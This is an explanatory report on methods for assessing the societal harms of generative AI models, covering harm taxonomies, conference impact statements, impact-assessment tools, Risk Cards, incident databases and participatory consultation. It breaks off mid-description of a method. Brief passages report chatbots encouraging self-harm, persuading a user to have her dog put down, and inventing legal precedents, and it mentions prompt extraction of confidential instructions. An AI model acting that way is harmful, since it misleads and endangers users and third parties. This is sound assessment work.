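# Assessing the societal harms of generative AI, and qualitative methods for finding harm in black-box models

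## What a harm assessment of a generative model is

A harm assessment of a generative model is a structured attempt to find out how an AI system that produces text, images or other media harms, or could harm, people and society. The assessor asks who would suffer, how badly, and what the developer or whoever deploys the system should do about it. Developers assess their own models, and academics, campaign groups and public bodies assess models they didn't build. The practice took shape from about 2017 and borrowed heavily from environmental law and research ethics.

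### The systems under assessment

*The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (Barnett, 2023) describes a generative model as a system that takes in vast amounts of training data and produces something new that could plausibly have belonged to that data. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous amount of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It answers a prompt by predicting one word or piece, adding it to the text, and repeating until the answer is complete. It usually picks among the likely continuations partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different answers. A text-to-image model learns from pictures with captions. Many of these models start from visual noise and remove it in small steps, guided at each step by the user's description, until a picture remains. Nothing in either procedure checks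 whether the output is true or fair. If the doctors in the training pictures are mostly men, a request for "a doctor" will tend to produce a man.

This first round of training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or turn down requests. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its outputs. They build a product around the result by adding standing instructions that the user never sees, filters on inputs and outputs, and perhaps web search or a memory of past conversations. Other companies can make a homework tutor, a hiring assistant or a companion app from the same model.

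A finding about the model may therefore not hold for the product, or vice versa. A filter can hide a stereotype that the base model readily produces. A companion app can make a lonely user dependent on it, which no number of isolated outputs would reveal. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that lists of harms drawn up for one type of model suit people who work on that model, but are poorly suited to products where several models run together and the context of use shapes the harm.

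### Harm, risk and impact

In this report, harm means a setback to the interests, rights or wellbeing of a person, group or society. Shelby and colleagues define it more concretely, as the adverse lived experiences that result from a system's deployment and operation in the world. Under either definition, a model's output becomes a harm only when it affects somebody, for example by humiliating or misleading them or causing them to lose a job. Risk is harm that may happen, weighted by its likelihood and severity. Impact is the broadest term and covers any effect on people, good or bad. In practice, assessments often count only the effects their forms have room for. Iga Kozlowska, summarising research on such forms in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), warns that impacts are only proxies for the harm that people experience.

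Shelby and colleagues gathered 172 articles and frameworks to find out what kinds of harm researchers had described. They coded every description of harm in them and grouped the codes into five kinds.

Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans or erases members of a social group. A subtle example from the literature on language models is writing about "women doctors" as if the word "doctor" already implied a man. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds information, an opportunity or a resource, as when software that matches applicants to employers ranks men's CVs above everyone else's. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. The standard example is speech recognition that mishears Black speakers more often than white speakers.

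Interpersonal harm occurs when a system damages relations between people or a person's control over their own life. For example, somebody might use an image generator to make sexual pictures of a woman without her consent. Social-system harm builds up across a society and may have no single identifiable victim, as when automated accounts flood a debate with propaganda and create a false appearance of mass agreement.

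These categories vary in breadth and overlap, so they work best as a source of questions. Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm were established terms before the review, and the researchers sorted 14, 11 and 10 codes into them, respectively. Interpersonal harm took in 66 codes and social-system harm 68. Both are very broad categories, and the second includes disinformation, unemployment and the water that data centres use. About 80% of the articles described more than one kind of harm. A single fake sexual image of a politician, for example, could demean women as a group, violate one woman's privacy and discourage others from standing for office. Shelby and colleagues add that their sources are academic and mostly Eurocentric, that they left out advocacy by affected communities, and that any fixed scheme can narrow the imagination of the people who use it.

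### Black boxes and two kinds of finding

A model is a black box to an assessor who can send it prompts and observe its outputs but cannot see its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), training data or internal workings. The same model may be open to its developer's engineers, and outsiders can have different levels of access. A system can be a black box because it is kept secret or because it is complex. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) used the phrase for opaque software in public agencies that operated beyond meaningful scrutiny and accountability.

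An assessor working from a model's outputs alone can show that it produces demeaning pictures of some group, but can seldom show why. The assessor also sees only a sample of those outputs, so a hundred harmless answers are weak evidence that the next million will be harmless, especially when other users will phrase their requests in ways the assessor never thought of.

An assessor's findings can be quantitative, giving an amount or a frequency, or qualitative, describing what an output or an experience means, for whom, and why. The research on speech recognition that Shelby and colleagues review includes both. One study measured word error rates, roughly the share of words that a system gets wrong, and found 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. In a second study, one user reported modifying the way they talked to get a clear response, and another said that the technology did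 not feel inclusive when they had to change how they spoke and who they were.

The error rates measure the size of the gap but not its effects on people. Users' accounts show that it causes extra work and estrangement, though they cannot establish how many people are affected. Either method can also mislead when used alone. For example, a speaker who has learned to flatten her accent for the machine will be counted in the next measurement as someone it serves well. The taxonomy of Shelby and colleagues includes "increased labor" and "alienation" as separate sub-types of harm, and it took people's own descriptions to show what these harms involve.

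Someone has to work out what makes an image demeaning before anyone can count demeaning images, and the people depicted often understand this better than the assessor does.

### The NeurIPS experiment

The largest trial of harm assessment among AI researchers began in 2020, when the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, required every submitted paper to include a statement of its broader impact. The statement had to cover possible consequences for society, both good and bad. Hecht and colleagues had earlier called for something similar. The official guidance was limited, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply to them.

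In a qualitative study of how researchers write about consequences, Nanayakkara and colleagues sorted the contents of a sample of 300 statements into themes. They recorded whether authors described effects as good or bad, how specific and certain the authors were, which areas of life they mentioned and which remedies they proposed. Bias came up in 24% of the sample, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment and interpretability in 10% each, and labour in 6%. Some authors left out negative consequences, declared that there were none, or mentioned them briefly. Others wrote only about effects on their own technical field.

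Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, then measured the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The shortest statement was "Not applicable". About 10% of papers opted out in this way, including 25% in theory, 2% in applications and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. To gauge tone, the researchers counted synonyms of "positive", which occurred 4.6 times per statement on average, and of "negative", which occurred 3.6 times. They call this a crude proxy, and it is, because an author who writes that a method could help hospitals has named a benefit without using any of the words on the list. Nanayakkara and colleagues also found a lean towards benefits by reading statements, which makes the result more credible.

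The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and is recognisably a harm assessment of a generative model. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. Most authors of other papers did nothing comparable. A survey cited by Ashurst and colleagues found that the vast majority of respondents had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. The requirement set no standard of quality and gave authors little reason to examine closely the harm their own work might do.

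Even so, a weak requirement may be better than none. Barnett reviewed 171 papers, from February 2018 to February 2023, on models that generate music, speech and other sound. Of these, 65% mentioned possible benefits to society, but only 16 papers (under 10%) discussed possible negative effects. Among the NeurIPS statements, 80% contained at least one synonym of "negative". The comparison is rough because the fields and counting methods differ.

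NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year and replaced it with a checklist, in which potential negative impact was one item among many. Its program chairs explained the decision in a blog post, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), saying that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom over where to discuss it. The discussion now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that authors could use the extra page for anything else.

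NeurIPS (2026) still does not require a "broader impacts" section, though it expects authors to consider negative effects and lets them discuss these anywhere in the paper. The organisers reject any paper that lacks the checklist before it reaches review. The guidance on the checklist's broader-impacts item has improved a good deal since 2020. It asks authors to consider harm that arises when a technology works as intended, gives wrong results, or is misused. Authors might mention deepfakes used for disinformation if they improve the quality of a generative model, but need not if they speed up the training of neural networks in general.

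But "no" is an acceptable answer, and in general not a ground for rejection. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (November 2026), a statistics paper, answered "No" to the broader-impacts question and explained that it had briefly discussed a benefit but had not addressed any negative impact. That may be reasonable for a paper on statistical testing, and the candour is at least useful to readers. Language technology conferences have also moved towards disclosure. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that authors' completed checklists would appear alongside their accepted papers from EMNLP 2025 onwards.

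### Algorithmic impact assessments

A parallel line of work began with government purchases of software. In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed impact statements for predictive policing systems. The following year Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute in New York set out a general scheme for public agencies. They modelled it on the environmental impact statement, which US federal agencies must prepare before actions that affect the "quality of the human environment". An agency that wanted an automated decision system would tell the public about it before buying, assess its likely effects on fairness and justice, invite comments, give outside researchers access once the system was running, and offer affected people a way to challenge it. Data protection assessments already existed under European law, but organisations did not have to publish them.

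According to the World Privacy Forum (2024), Canadian federal agencies have had to complete an algorithmic impact assessment since April 2019, and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police is among those that have done so. The current version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The percentage of risk points places a project at one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool reduces the risk score by 15%. For instance, a project with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III (high impact), but the deduction lowers it to 45%, which is Level II (moderate).

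Numerical scores make systems easy to compare. But under the instructions, departments must choose the lowest-scoring option whenever they do not know the answer, so an unknown risk is scored as a low one. For a department that has bought a black-box system, not knowing should raise the risk score instead.

*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) applies an earlier lesson from environmental assessment to algorithms, that how a scheme structures accountability matters more than what it makes people write down. Communities gained from environmental reports because they could go to court over them. Kozlowska similarly concludes that algorithmic assessments do not work unless some body can compel the developer to act on the findings. The NeurIPS statements had no such body, only an ethics review for papers that reviewers flagged.

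Generative models fit neither tradition well. A NeurIPS author often writes about a method with no particular use in mind, while a Canadian government department assesses one system for one kind of decision. A language model has observable behaviour, as the department's system does, but its uses are as open-ended as those of the author's method.

### The steps of an assessment

No single standard governs harm assessments, but the schemes above imply a similar sequence of steps. *Ethics Whitepaper* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) recommends involving the people a language model will affect before development begins, while they can still object to it. Assessors also repeat steps. Canadian departments, for example, complete their questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live.

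1. To set the scope, the assessor decides which model or product, in which version and for which uses, is under assessment, and which kinds of harm to look for.
2. The assessor identifies the stakeholders, including people who will never use the system but whom it may depict, judge or displace, and decides how to involve them.
3. Anticipation means working out, with those people where possible, how the system could cause harm when it works, when it fails and when someone misuses it.
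4. Because nobody can test for everything, the assessor ranks the possible harms by severity, likelihood, the number of people they would reach and how far anyone could undo them.
5. In testing, the assessor prompts the system, interprets what it produces, and measures whatever the interpretation has made countable.
6. The report sets out the methods, the findings, the gaps and the proposed remedies, and it should reach someone with the power to demand changes.
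7. Monitoring continues after release, when the developer and outsiders look for harms that nobody foresaw and reopen the assessment if the system or its uses change.

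## Deciding which harms to look for and who might suffer them

Assessors who start without a list tend to think of harms that have been in the news or that could affect people like themselves. The usual remedy is a taxonomy, a categorized list of harms that other people have predicted or observed. Someone assessing a homework tutor for schoolchildren could go through the five types of harm that Shelby and colleagues distinguish and ask how the tutor might cause each one. Do its examples always make the scientist a man? Does it correct a pupil's dialect as though it were a mistake? Would a child who relies on it stop asking the teacher? A school can work through 20 questions like these in an afternoon, whereas it could never finish answering "what could go wrong?", and a critic can see afterwards which questions it skipped.

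### One checklist for the model, another for society

A general-purpose model is harder to assess than a homework tutor because nobody knows yet what people will build with it. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) therefore drew up two lists in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*. The first covers what an assessor can examine in a "base system", meaning a model and its components before anyone has settled on an application, even if developers have already trained the model to answer questions. The second covers what happens among people and institutions once the model is in use. Thirty experts from industry, academia, civil society and government began the work in two workshops, 30 more researchers built on it at a conference in 2023, and contributors spent a year reviewing the literature on each category.

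The list for base systems has seven categories. Put as questions, with the places where an outsider could look for answers, they are:

| Category | Question for the assessor | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Which groups do the outputs demean, caricature or leave out? | Outputs |
| Cultural values and sensitive content | Whose idea of what is offensive or normal do the outputs follow? | Outputs, read by people from the cultures concerned |
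| Disparate performance | For which languages, accents or groups does the model work worse? | Outputs, compared group by group |
| Privacy and data protection | Does the model reveal personal details, and did people agree to the use of their data? | Outputs in part; the developer's records |
| Financial costs | Who can afford to build, test or use the model? | Published prices; the developer's accounts |
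| Environmental costs | How much energy do training and use consume, and with what emissions? | Records of developers, data centres and equipment makers |
| Data and content moderation labour | Who labelled and filtered the material, for what pay and with what support? | Records of developers and contractors; workers' own accounts |

An outsider can learn a good deal about stereotypes, cultural values and unequal performance just by prompting a model, but cannot learn about energy use or labelling work from its outputs. Solaiman and colleagues describe information about emissions as scarce and the documentation of crowd workers' conditions as minimal or non-existent. An assessor with only black-box access should list these categories as unanswered, since readers will otherwise assume they were checked and no problems were found. An outsider can partly assess what a model costs to use. Companies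 often charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and some languages need more tokens than English to express the same request. Anyone can check this with a price list and a few test sentences.

The list for society has five categories. Trustworthiness and autonomy covers trust in the media, overreliance on outputs, and people's privacy and sense of self. Inequality, marginalisation and violence covers the erasure of communities, exclusion that becomes entrenched over time, and abusive content. Concentration of authority covers surveillance, military use, and the spread of one culture's norms to others. Labour and creativity covers ownership and jobs. Ecosystem and environment covers the gap between those with and without computing resources, and damage to the planet.

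Each category on the first list connects to at least one on the second. For instance, a developer might filter out slurs to make a model less offensive. If members of the insulted group have reclaimed one of those words, the filter also removes part of how they speak. The group would then experience erasure even though the developer recorded an improvement on sensitive content.

### What falls outside the list

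Every list of harms reflects decisions about what to include. Solaiman and colleagues concentrate on active, measurable harms that are already documented or follow directly from current methods, which excludes many slow or new harms. They also point out that work on bias has centred on groups protected by United States and United Nations guidelines, though people outside those groups suffer harm too. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) cites a complaint by Abercrombie and colleagues that researchers wrote most taxonomies for one another and for policymakers. Abercrombie and colleagues wrote theirs for the general public and added physical and psychological harm.

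Running a test for a category of harm can also give assessors false confidence. An automatic test for stereotypes may flag the true statement that many people in some population are lactose intolerant, yet miss a coded insult. Solaiman and colleagues recommend giving all categories equal importance. This is a fair way to stop assessors from testing only what is easy to test, but it doesn't help an assessor with only two weeks decide what to leave out.

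A list can also make unstudied harms look as well supported as those researchers have studied. In *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh (2023) dealt with this by separating predictions of risks from empirical studies of them. They started from eight papers, searched outwards, and identified 22 risks under three headings: discrimination and exclusion, harmful misuse, and misinformation and disinformation. For each risk, they named the people affected and the type of harm, then cited the papers that anticipated it and the papers that "observed" it, meaning those that studied it empirically.

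Nine of the 22 risks, including racial and gender bias, have citations to both predictions and observations. Three have only predictions: violent or taboo content, fraud, and miscommunication between cultures. Six have only observations: class bias, disability bias, sexualised images of children, privacy infringement, copyright infringement, and bias in tools that detect fakes. The remaining four have no citations: religious bias and ageism; dialect bias; the psychological harm of moderating images before release; and cybersecurity threats.

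The six risks with only observations suggest that foresight alone can miss harms. In one study that Bird and colleagues cite, more than 30% of the images that a Stable Diffusion model produced for prompts mentioning girls as young as 12 were sexualised. Neither model in the study exceeded 11% for boys of any age. The typology cites no earlier paper that predicted this. However, a risk can count as observed on little evidence, as the entries for class bias and disability bias rest on the same single study. Missing citations reflect a lack of attention from researchers and are not evidence of safety. The review dates from 2023, so later work has probably filled some of the gaps, but an assessor can still use its format to mark each entry on a checklist as predicted, studied or neither.

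### Risk Cards

Whether a harm on the list deserves attention depends on the product. A false statement hardly matters in a fairy tale written by a chatbot, but it matters a great deal in an answer about how to vote. Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built a method around this in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*. They treat a model's behaviour as a hazard, which causes harm only in some circumstances. They find taxonomies too broad for judging a single deployment, and the documentation of a single model too narrow, since many models share the same risks.

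A Risk Card is a reusable record of one risk. It contains the risk's name and definition, evidence or a realistic scenario, and the risk's place in existing taxonomies. It also lists who could suffer which kind of harm and what has to happen for the harm to occur. It ends with a sample prompt and a real output. The card omits the model's name because models change so quickly that the example would soon misrepresent the model.

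The cards distinguish five parties who could suffer harm: the company providing the model, the developers who handle its outputs, readers, anyone who publishes or shares a text, and outside groups whom the text describes. Derczynski and colleagues use Shelby and colleagues' five types of harm and add legal harm. Their card for hate speech lists psychological harm to readers, social harm to the group under attack and legal harm to the publisher. The card treats the harm to readers and to the group as intrinsic to the text, but the publisher is at risk only after publishing the text without disavowing it.

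Their card for prompt extraction describes a much longer chain of events. After a chatbot reveals its operator's confidential instructions, an outsider must obtain them, recognise them as genuine and act on them before harm follows, so the operator has several chances to prevent it. Other harms need repetition, as when automated accounts fake mass agreement. An assessor who tests one prompt at a time will never see that harm, and writing down what must happen before it occurs is a good way to notice that the test will miss it.

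To use the cards, an assessor describes the application and its expected users, records the model version and settings, and picks the relevant cards. Context can change which cards are relevant. Members of the Reddit forum Wall Street Bets, for example, are content to call themselves by ableist terms, so the same word may need a different judgement there than in a hospital's chatbot. The assessor then tries to elicit each harm by hand, counting both failed and successful attempts. Derczynski and colleagues prefer hand testing partly because errors in automatic scoring can go unnoticed. They report that some automatic filters treated "toot" as profane, which caused trouble when people applied them to Mastodon, a social network where posts were called toots.

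The public starter set of cards includes only risks with documentable harm. This keeps vague worries out of a shared collection, but it also favours harms that people have already studied. The four risks for which Bird and colleagues found no literature would have been hard to include. However, the format allows a clear scenario in place of a citation, so an assessor who suspects that an image generator misreads a dialect can still write a card for that risk.

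### The people to identify

Published lists of stakeholders, meaning everyone with something to gain or lose from a system, differ. Bird and colleagues distinguish people who made the training images from people who appear in them. Risk Cards include publishers but not the people whose work went into the training data. Neither list has a separate category for the workers who label data and moderate content. It is safer to combine the lists, which gives at least seven groups.

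The most obvious group to consider is users, who may believe false answers, come to depend on a system or find that it works badly in their language. A user can be a company or public body as well as an individual. Some people who want to use a system can't, or can't use it well. Commercial image generators are often unavailable in certain territories, and getting good results requires fluency in the language and dialect of the training data.

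People depicted or discussed in an output may never have used the system and may not know the output exists. Some belong to a group that the output caricatures, while others are depicted as individuals, such as a woman whose face somebody has put into a pornographic video. Bird and colleagues add that women, people of colour and LGBTQ+ people often have less power to contest a falsehood about themselves, so the same fake can do them more damage.

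The people who created the training data and the people who appear in it can have conflicting interests. A photographer may have agreed to the use of a picture when the person in it had not. Much of the public argument has been about photographers' and artists' copyright, but Bird and colleagues draw attention to the people in the pictures, including sex workers, who tend to be overlooked in discussions of explicit training images. They also note that the image dataset LAION-5B contained private medical information.

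Data labellers and content moderators read and view the worst material so that users don't have to. Solaiman and colleagues want assessors to ask about pay, breaks, psychological support and limits on exposure to traumatic content. Answers are hard to get because developers often outsource the work, and workers on precarious contracts risk losing those contracts if they document bad conditions.

Some people are affected by decisions that others make using a model's outputs. They include a job applicant whose CV a manager summarises with a chatbot, a patient whose doctor consults one, and a client whose lawyer uses one to do the research. These people don't see the prompt, and because they may not learn that a model was used, they are hard to find and unlikely to complain.

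Generative AI can harm bystanders, who are neither the subject nor the target of its use. Several magazines closed their online submission portals after machine-written stories overwhelmed the editors, which also shut out writers who had written their own. A student can be harmed even when nobody used a model, if a teacher wrongly accuses her of cheating with one. Solaiman and colleagues report that detection software often mistakes the work of non-native speakers for machine writing.

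Society as a whole is the hardest to consult. An assessor cannot interview an entire electorate about its loss of trust, and the people affected by environmental harm may live on another continent. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the harms from mining, data centres' water use and carbon emissions fall disproportionately on the Global South. An assessor can use proxies, such as surveys of trust repeated over the years or figures on water use near a data centre, and should specify who is affected wherever possible.

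### Who has suffered harm in 499 incidents

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of reported incidents, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, to find out whom generative AI had actually harmed. They kept the 499 incidents that involved generative AI. Two researchers trained together on a random 10% of these, coded the rest independently, and met regularly to settle disagreements. For each incident, they recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every contributing failure.

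In *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a slide presentation of the study, Li and Bickersteth describe a Colorado lawyer who asked ChatGPT for precedents and filed a motion citing cases the chatbot had invented. The coders recorded two failures, the model's invention ("hallucination") and the lawyer's improper use. They also recorded harm to the lawyer's reputation and to the civil liberties of the client, who had not used the chatbot.

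The study sorts 41 harms into 12 categories. The counts below add up to more than 499 because an incident could have two harms.

| Category | Times coded | Most frequent harm in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation or interference (95) |
| Misinformation | 84 | Spreading false beliefs (68) |
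| Societal and cultural | 80 | Overburdened systems, such as submission portals (26) |
| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
| Psychological | 69 | Sexualisation (46) |
| Financial and business | 62 | Loss of money or earnings (52) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Cyber-attacks, and excluding people from control of their data (11 each) |
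| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process (13) |
| Physical | 9 | Loss of life (5) |
| Environmental | 2 | Pollution, and excessive energy use (1 each) |

The ranking depends partly on how the researchers grouped the harms. "Autonomy" comes first because it combines impersonation with the loss of copyright and similar rights, and another team might well have separated the two.

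Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. In all but one case in the autonomy category, the harm fell on people or organisations other than the user. The most common failure was malicious use, which the coders found in 198 incidents, or about 40%. Much of it involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. When the system harmed its own user or operator, the most common failure was hallucination. Li and colleagues conclude that testing what a model can do mainly addresses harm to users, and that protecting everyone else requires examining how people use it. They add that users and developers have little incentive to prevent the harm, because most of it falls on others while users get most of the benefits.

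An earlier study of 639 AI incidents, by Velázquez and colleagues, found instead that the great majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself, since the earlier study covered all kinds of AI. Their explanation is plausible, and research on speech generators also found that most of the harm fell on people other than the user. But Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents, while Li and colleagues did it by hand, so the method may explain some of the gap. Meta, which develops generative models, partly funded the study by Li and colleagues. The study's emphasis on misuse is convenient for developers, but it also recommends closer scrutiny of openly released models, several of which are Meta's.

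When a report didn't say whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed the worst case. In one such report, a chatbot had persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and they coded it as though the decision had been wrong. The totals therefore include some harms that may not have occurred.

### The trouble with learning from the news

Li and colleagues warn that their incidents probably don't reflect the range or frequency of generative AI's harms. Both databases define an incident as a single event, which excludes harms that build up over years. Deepfakes attract press coverage, but workers who secretly use chatbots have good reason to keep quiet, and companies have little reason to publicise problems they find in testing.

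This bias affects the study's main finding. Lost skills, dependence and isolation accumulate slowly, and Li and colleagues think these harms may fall largely on users. If so, the news would under-report harm to users in particular. We can safely conclude that generative AI harms many people who never chose to use it, but it's much less certain that they outnumber the users it harms.

Other researchers who use such databases report the same problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) observes that the AI Incident Database relies almost exclusively on English-language media reports, favours surprising or controversial events, and reflects people's reporting habits more than what happens. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, adds that large English-speaking AI companies are over-represented. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving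 children, but every account comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from a child.

Even a true rise in reports is hard to interpret. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that raw counts mix together how readily people report incidents, how many people use the technology, and how often a given amount of use does harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in a user in the United States. They found two entries for 2024, each describing one case, and 12 for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Most of the increase probably comes from three entries that each summarised many conversations, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.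 The count of entries rose sixfold and the count of conversations at least five-thousandfold, but neither increase shows how much more dangerous chatbots had become.

Other sources have other gaps. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a taxonomy from Reddit comments and compared it with one from researchers at MIT. Redditors discussed addiction, deepfakes and vendors' hype at length, but the taxonomy built from their comments had no entry for environmental harm. Li and colleagues counted environmental harm only twice, though experts' taxonomies do include it. Similarly, researchers often write about stereotyping, but it was coded only 12 times among the 499 incidents. An assessor should therefore draw on at least one expert taxonomy, one collection of incidents and the accounts of people who live with the technology. If a harm appears in only one of these, that is a reason to investigate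 it further.

### Choosing and recruiting participants

The first step in involving people in an assessment is to decide whom to invite, and this choice is often based on convenience. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined how 37 AI projects had recruited participants and interviewed five researchers about their experience. The projects mostly recruited the system's users or the people who created and labelled its data. Some left out groups that were hard to engage and only indirectly connected with the system. One project developed a tool for healthcare workers without recruiting patients. These projects were building systems rather than assessing harm, but an assessor who recruited in the same way would miss most of the people in the incidents Li and colleagues studied. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) notes that research on participation addresses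 how to involve people more often than whom to involve.

A better procedure is to start from the list of stakeholders, identify the groups that could suffer most or would find it hardest to complain, and recruit from those first. An open call on social media mainly reaches people who are confident and already interested. Participants can recommend others (snowball sampling), which reaches people who ignore advertisements but tends to stay within one circle of acquaintances. Projects sampled by Kim and colleagues also offered online sessions and flexible hours. Practice in other fields suggests working through community liaisons, preparing materials suited to the culture concerned, and over-recruiting from minorities.

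Kim and colleagues conclude that good relationships with community groups matter more than any technique, and that projects should document how they recruited. Many of the 37 projects had left out important details, so a reader couldn't tell who had declined or never been invited. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own study. They approached ten researchers they already knew of, interviewed the five who agreed, and spoke to no community groups.

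No one participant can speak for a community. The director of a disability charity knows its members' complaints well, but may share few of their circumstances and may depend on funders. Religious or ethnic associations often reflect the views of their older or more established members. Solaiman and colleagues describe the same mistake in tests of cultural values, which commonly treat a country as a single culture and so measure the outlook of its dominant group. An assessor can reduce the problem by consulting more than one organisation, as well as people who belong to none, and by reporting disagreements instead of averaging them. Two groups can record such disagreements by writing different Risk Cards about the same harm.

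People also belong to several groups at once, and a harm may appear only where these overlap. In the study of sexualised images, a test of "children" that pooled boys and girls would have obscured the result, and a test of "women" would have missed it. Assessors can't check every combination, because five characteristics with four values each already give 1,024 groups, many of them too small for reliable statistics. Interviews and workshops are more practical here because a Deaf Black woman can describe what a model gets wrong about Deaf Black women without the assessor needing to recruit 500 others. Her account won't show how common the error is, but the assessor can use it to choose which of the 1,024 groups to test.

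Participants should be paid, because unpaid sessions select for people with time to spare. Kim and colleagues gave each researcher a $50 gift card for an hour's interview, and it's hard to see why a community member should be paid less. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) cites a warning by Sloane and colleagues that talk of inclusion can disguise cheap or free labelling work. Marking offensive outputs is skilled work for the developer, even if it's described as inclusion.

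### Whether consultation only lends respectability

A more basic objection to participation is that a developer can consult people about a decision it has already made and then cite the consultation as evidence of their consent. Critics call this "participation-washing". *The urban right to AI* (2026) explains it with a ladder that Sherry Arnstein devised in 1969 for town planning. On the bottom rungs, officials merely manage dissent. On the middle rungs, which Arnstein called tokenism, they inform and consult people but make every decision themselves. Residents share or hold power only near the top. User surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports belong on the middle rungs unless they come with enforceable rights.

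The evidence suggests that much AI participation is of this kind. *Participatory AI* (2025) describes a study that combined published research with interviews of practitioners and found that most participation came after developers had settled the core design. It also describes a study that applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research and found that most projects informed or consulted people, but few gave them any control. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, warns that pseudo-participation can legitimise the arrangements it appears to challenge. If so, a bad consultation can be worse than none, because it lets the developer claim the support of the people it consulted.

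One response is to consult people earlier. *The urban right to AI* argues that people need a say in setting the agenda, granting access to data and choosing the criteria for success. In a harm assessment, that means inviting participants before the list of harms is final and letting them add harms, remove them or object to the whole system. Assessors have to take such objections seriously. Solaiman and colleagues note that some Indigenous groups have resisted AI projects meant to include their languages, and an assessor who asks only how to improve such a project disregards their objection to it.

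Another reply is to make developers' promises checkable. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" that would link what community members contributed to later changes in the system, bind the developer to its commitments and reward contributors over time. The ledger would expose a developer who collected complaints and changed nothing, but, as with environmental impact reports, exposure changes little unless somebody can act on it.

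Defenders of consultation can also argue that it has purposes other than sharing power. *The Right to AI* (2025) accepts that technical oversight or legal accountability may limit participation in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice, but insists that people's views must have some way to influence decisions. Even a consultation without that influence can uncover a harm the assessor would have missed, and participants may be glad to have it on record. Such consultations work best when run by independent assessors, who have no product to defend. These assessors should tell people before they agree to take part that they have no power to change the product. Afterwards, they can publish participants' requests alongside what the developer did about them.

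## Anticipating harms before release and ranking them

An assessor with a list of harms and a list of people still has to work out how a particular product would harm a particular person. Before release there are no complaints or news reports about the product to learn from, so somebody has to imagine what could happen. Bird and colleagues found risks that had been observed but never predicted, which suggests that experts often fail at this. Researchers have responded by making the exercise more systematic, so that people consider combinations they would otherwise skip, and by inviting more people to take part.

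### Crossing people with failures

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, built their method on the "ethical matrix", a table first developed for thinking through biotechnology in food production. Each row is a stakeholder, and each column is a way in which the system could misbehave. For software that predicts whether a bank's loan applicants will repay, the method works like this:

1. The assessor describes the planned system in a sentence or two.
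2. GPT-3 proposes stakeholders, following a hand-written example for a different system, and the assessor corrects the list. The loan list had 11 entries, among them the applicant's family, the bank's employees and other banks.
3. The assessor chooses the misbehaviours. The study combined four pairs of options: the system wrongly says yes or wrongly says no; it errs once or repeatedly; the error is egregious or of unspecified severity; and the text names a type of harm, such as financial strain, or leaves it open. That makes 16 columns.
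4. For each of the 176 cells, the software writes a vignette, a short fictional situation that breaks off in mid-sentence. The reader might have to imagine being an applicant whom the system has wrongly turned down, and then finish a sentence that begins "you may be harmed because".
5. Crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay) and GPT-3 complete the sentences.
6. The assessor reads the answers and groups them by type of harm.

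The researchers wrote the vignettes in the second person because, in early trials, crowd workers engaged more deeply with "you" than with a named character.

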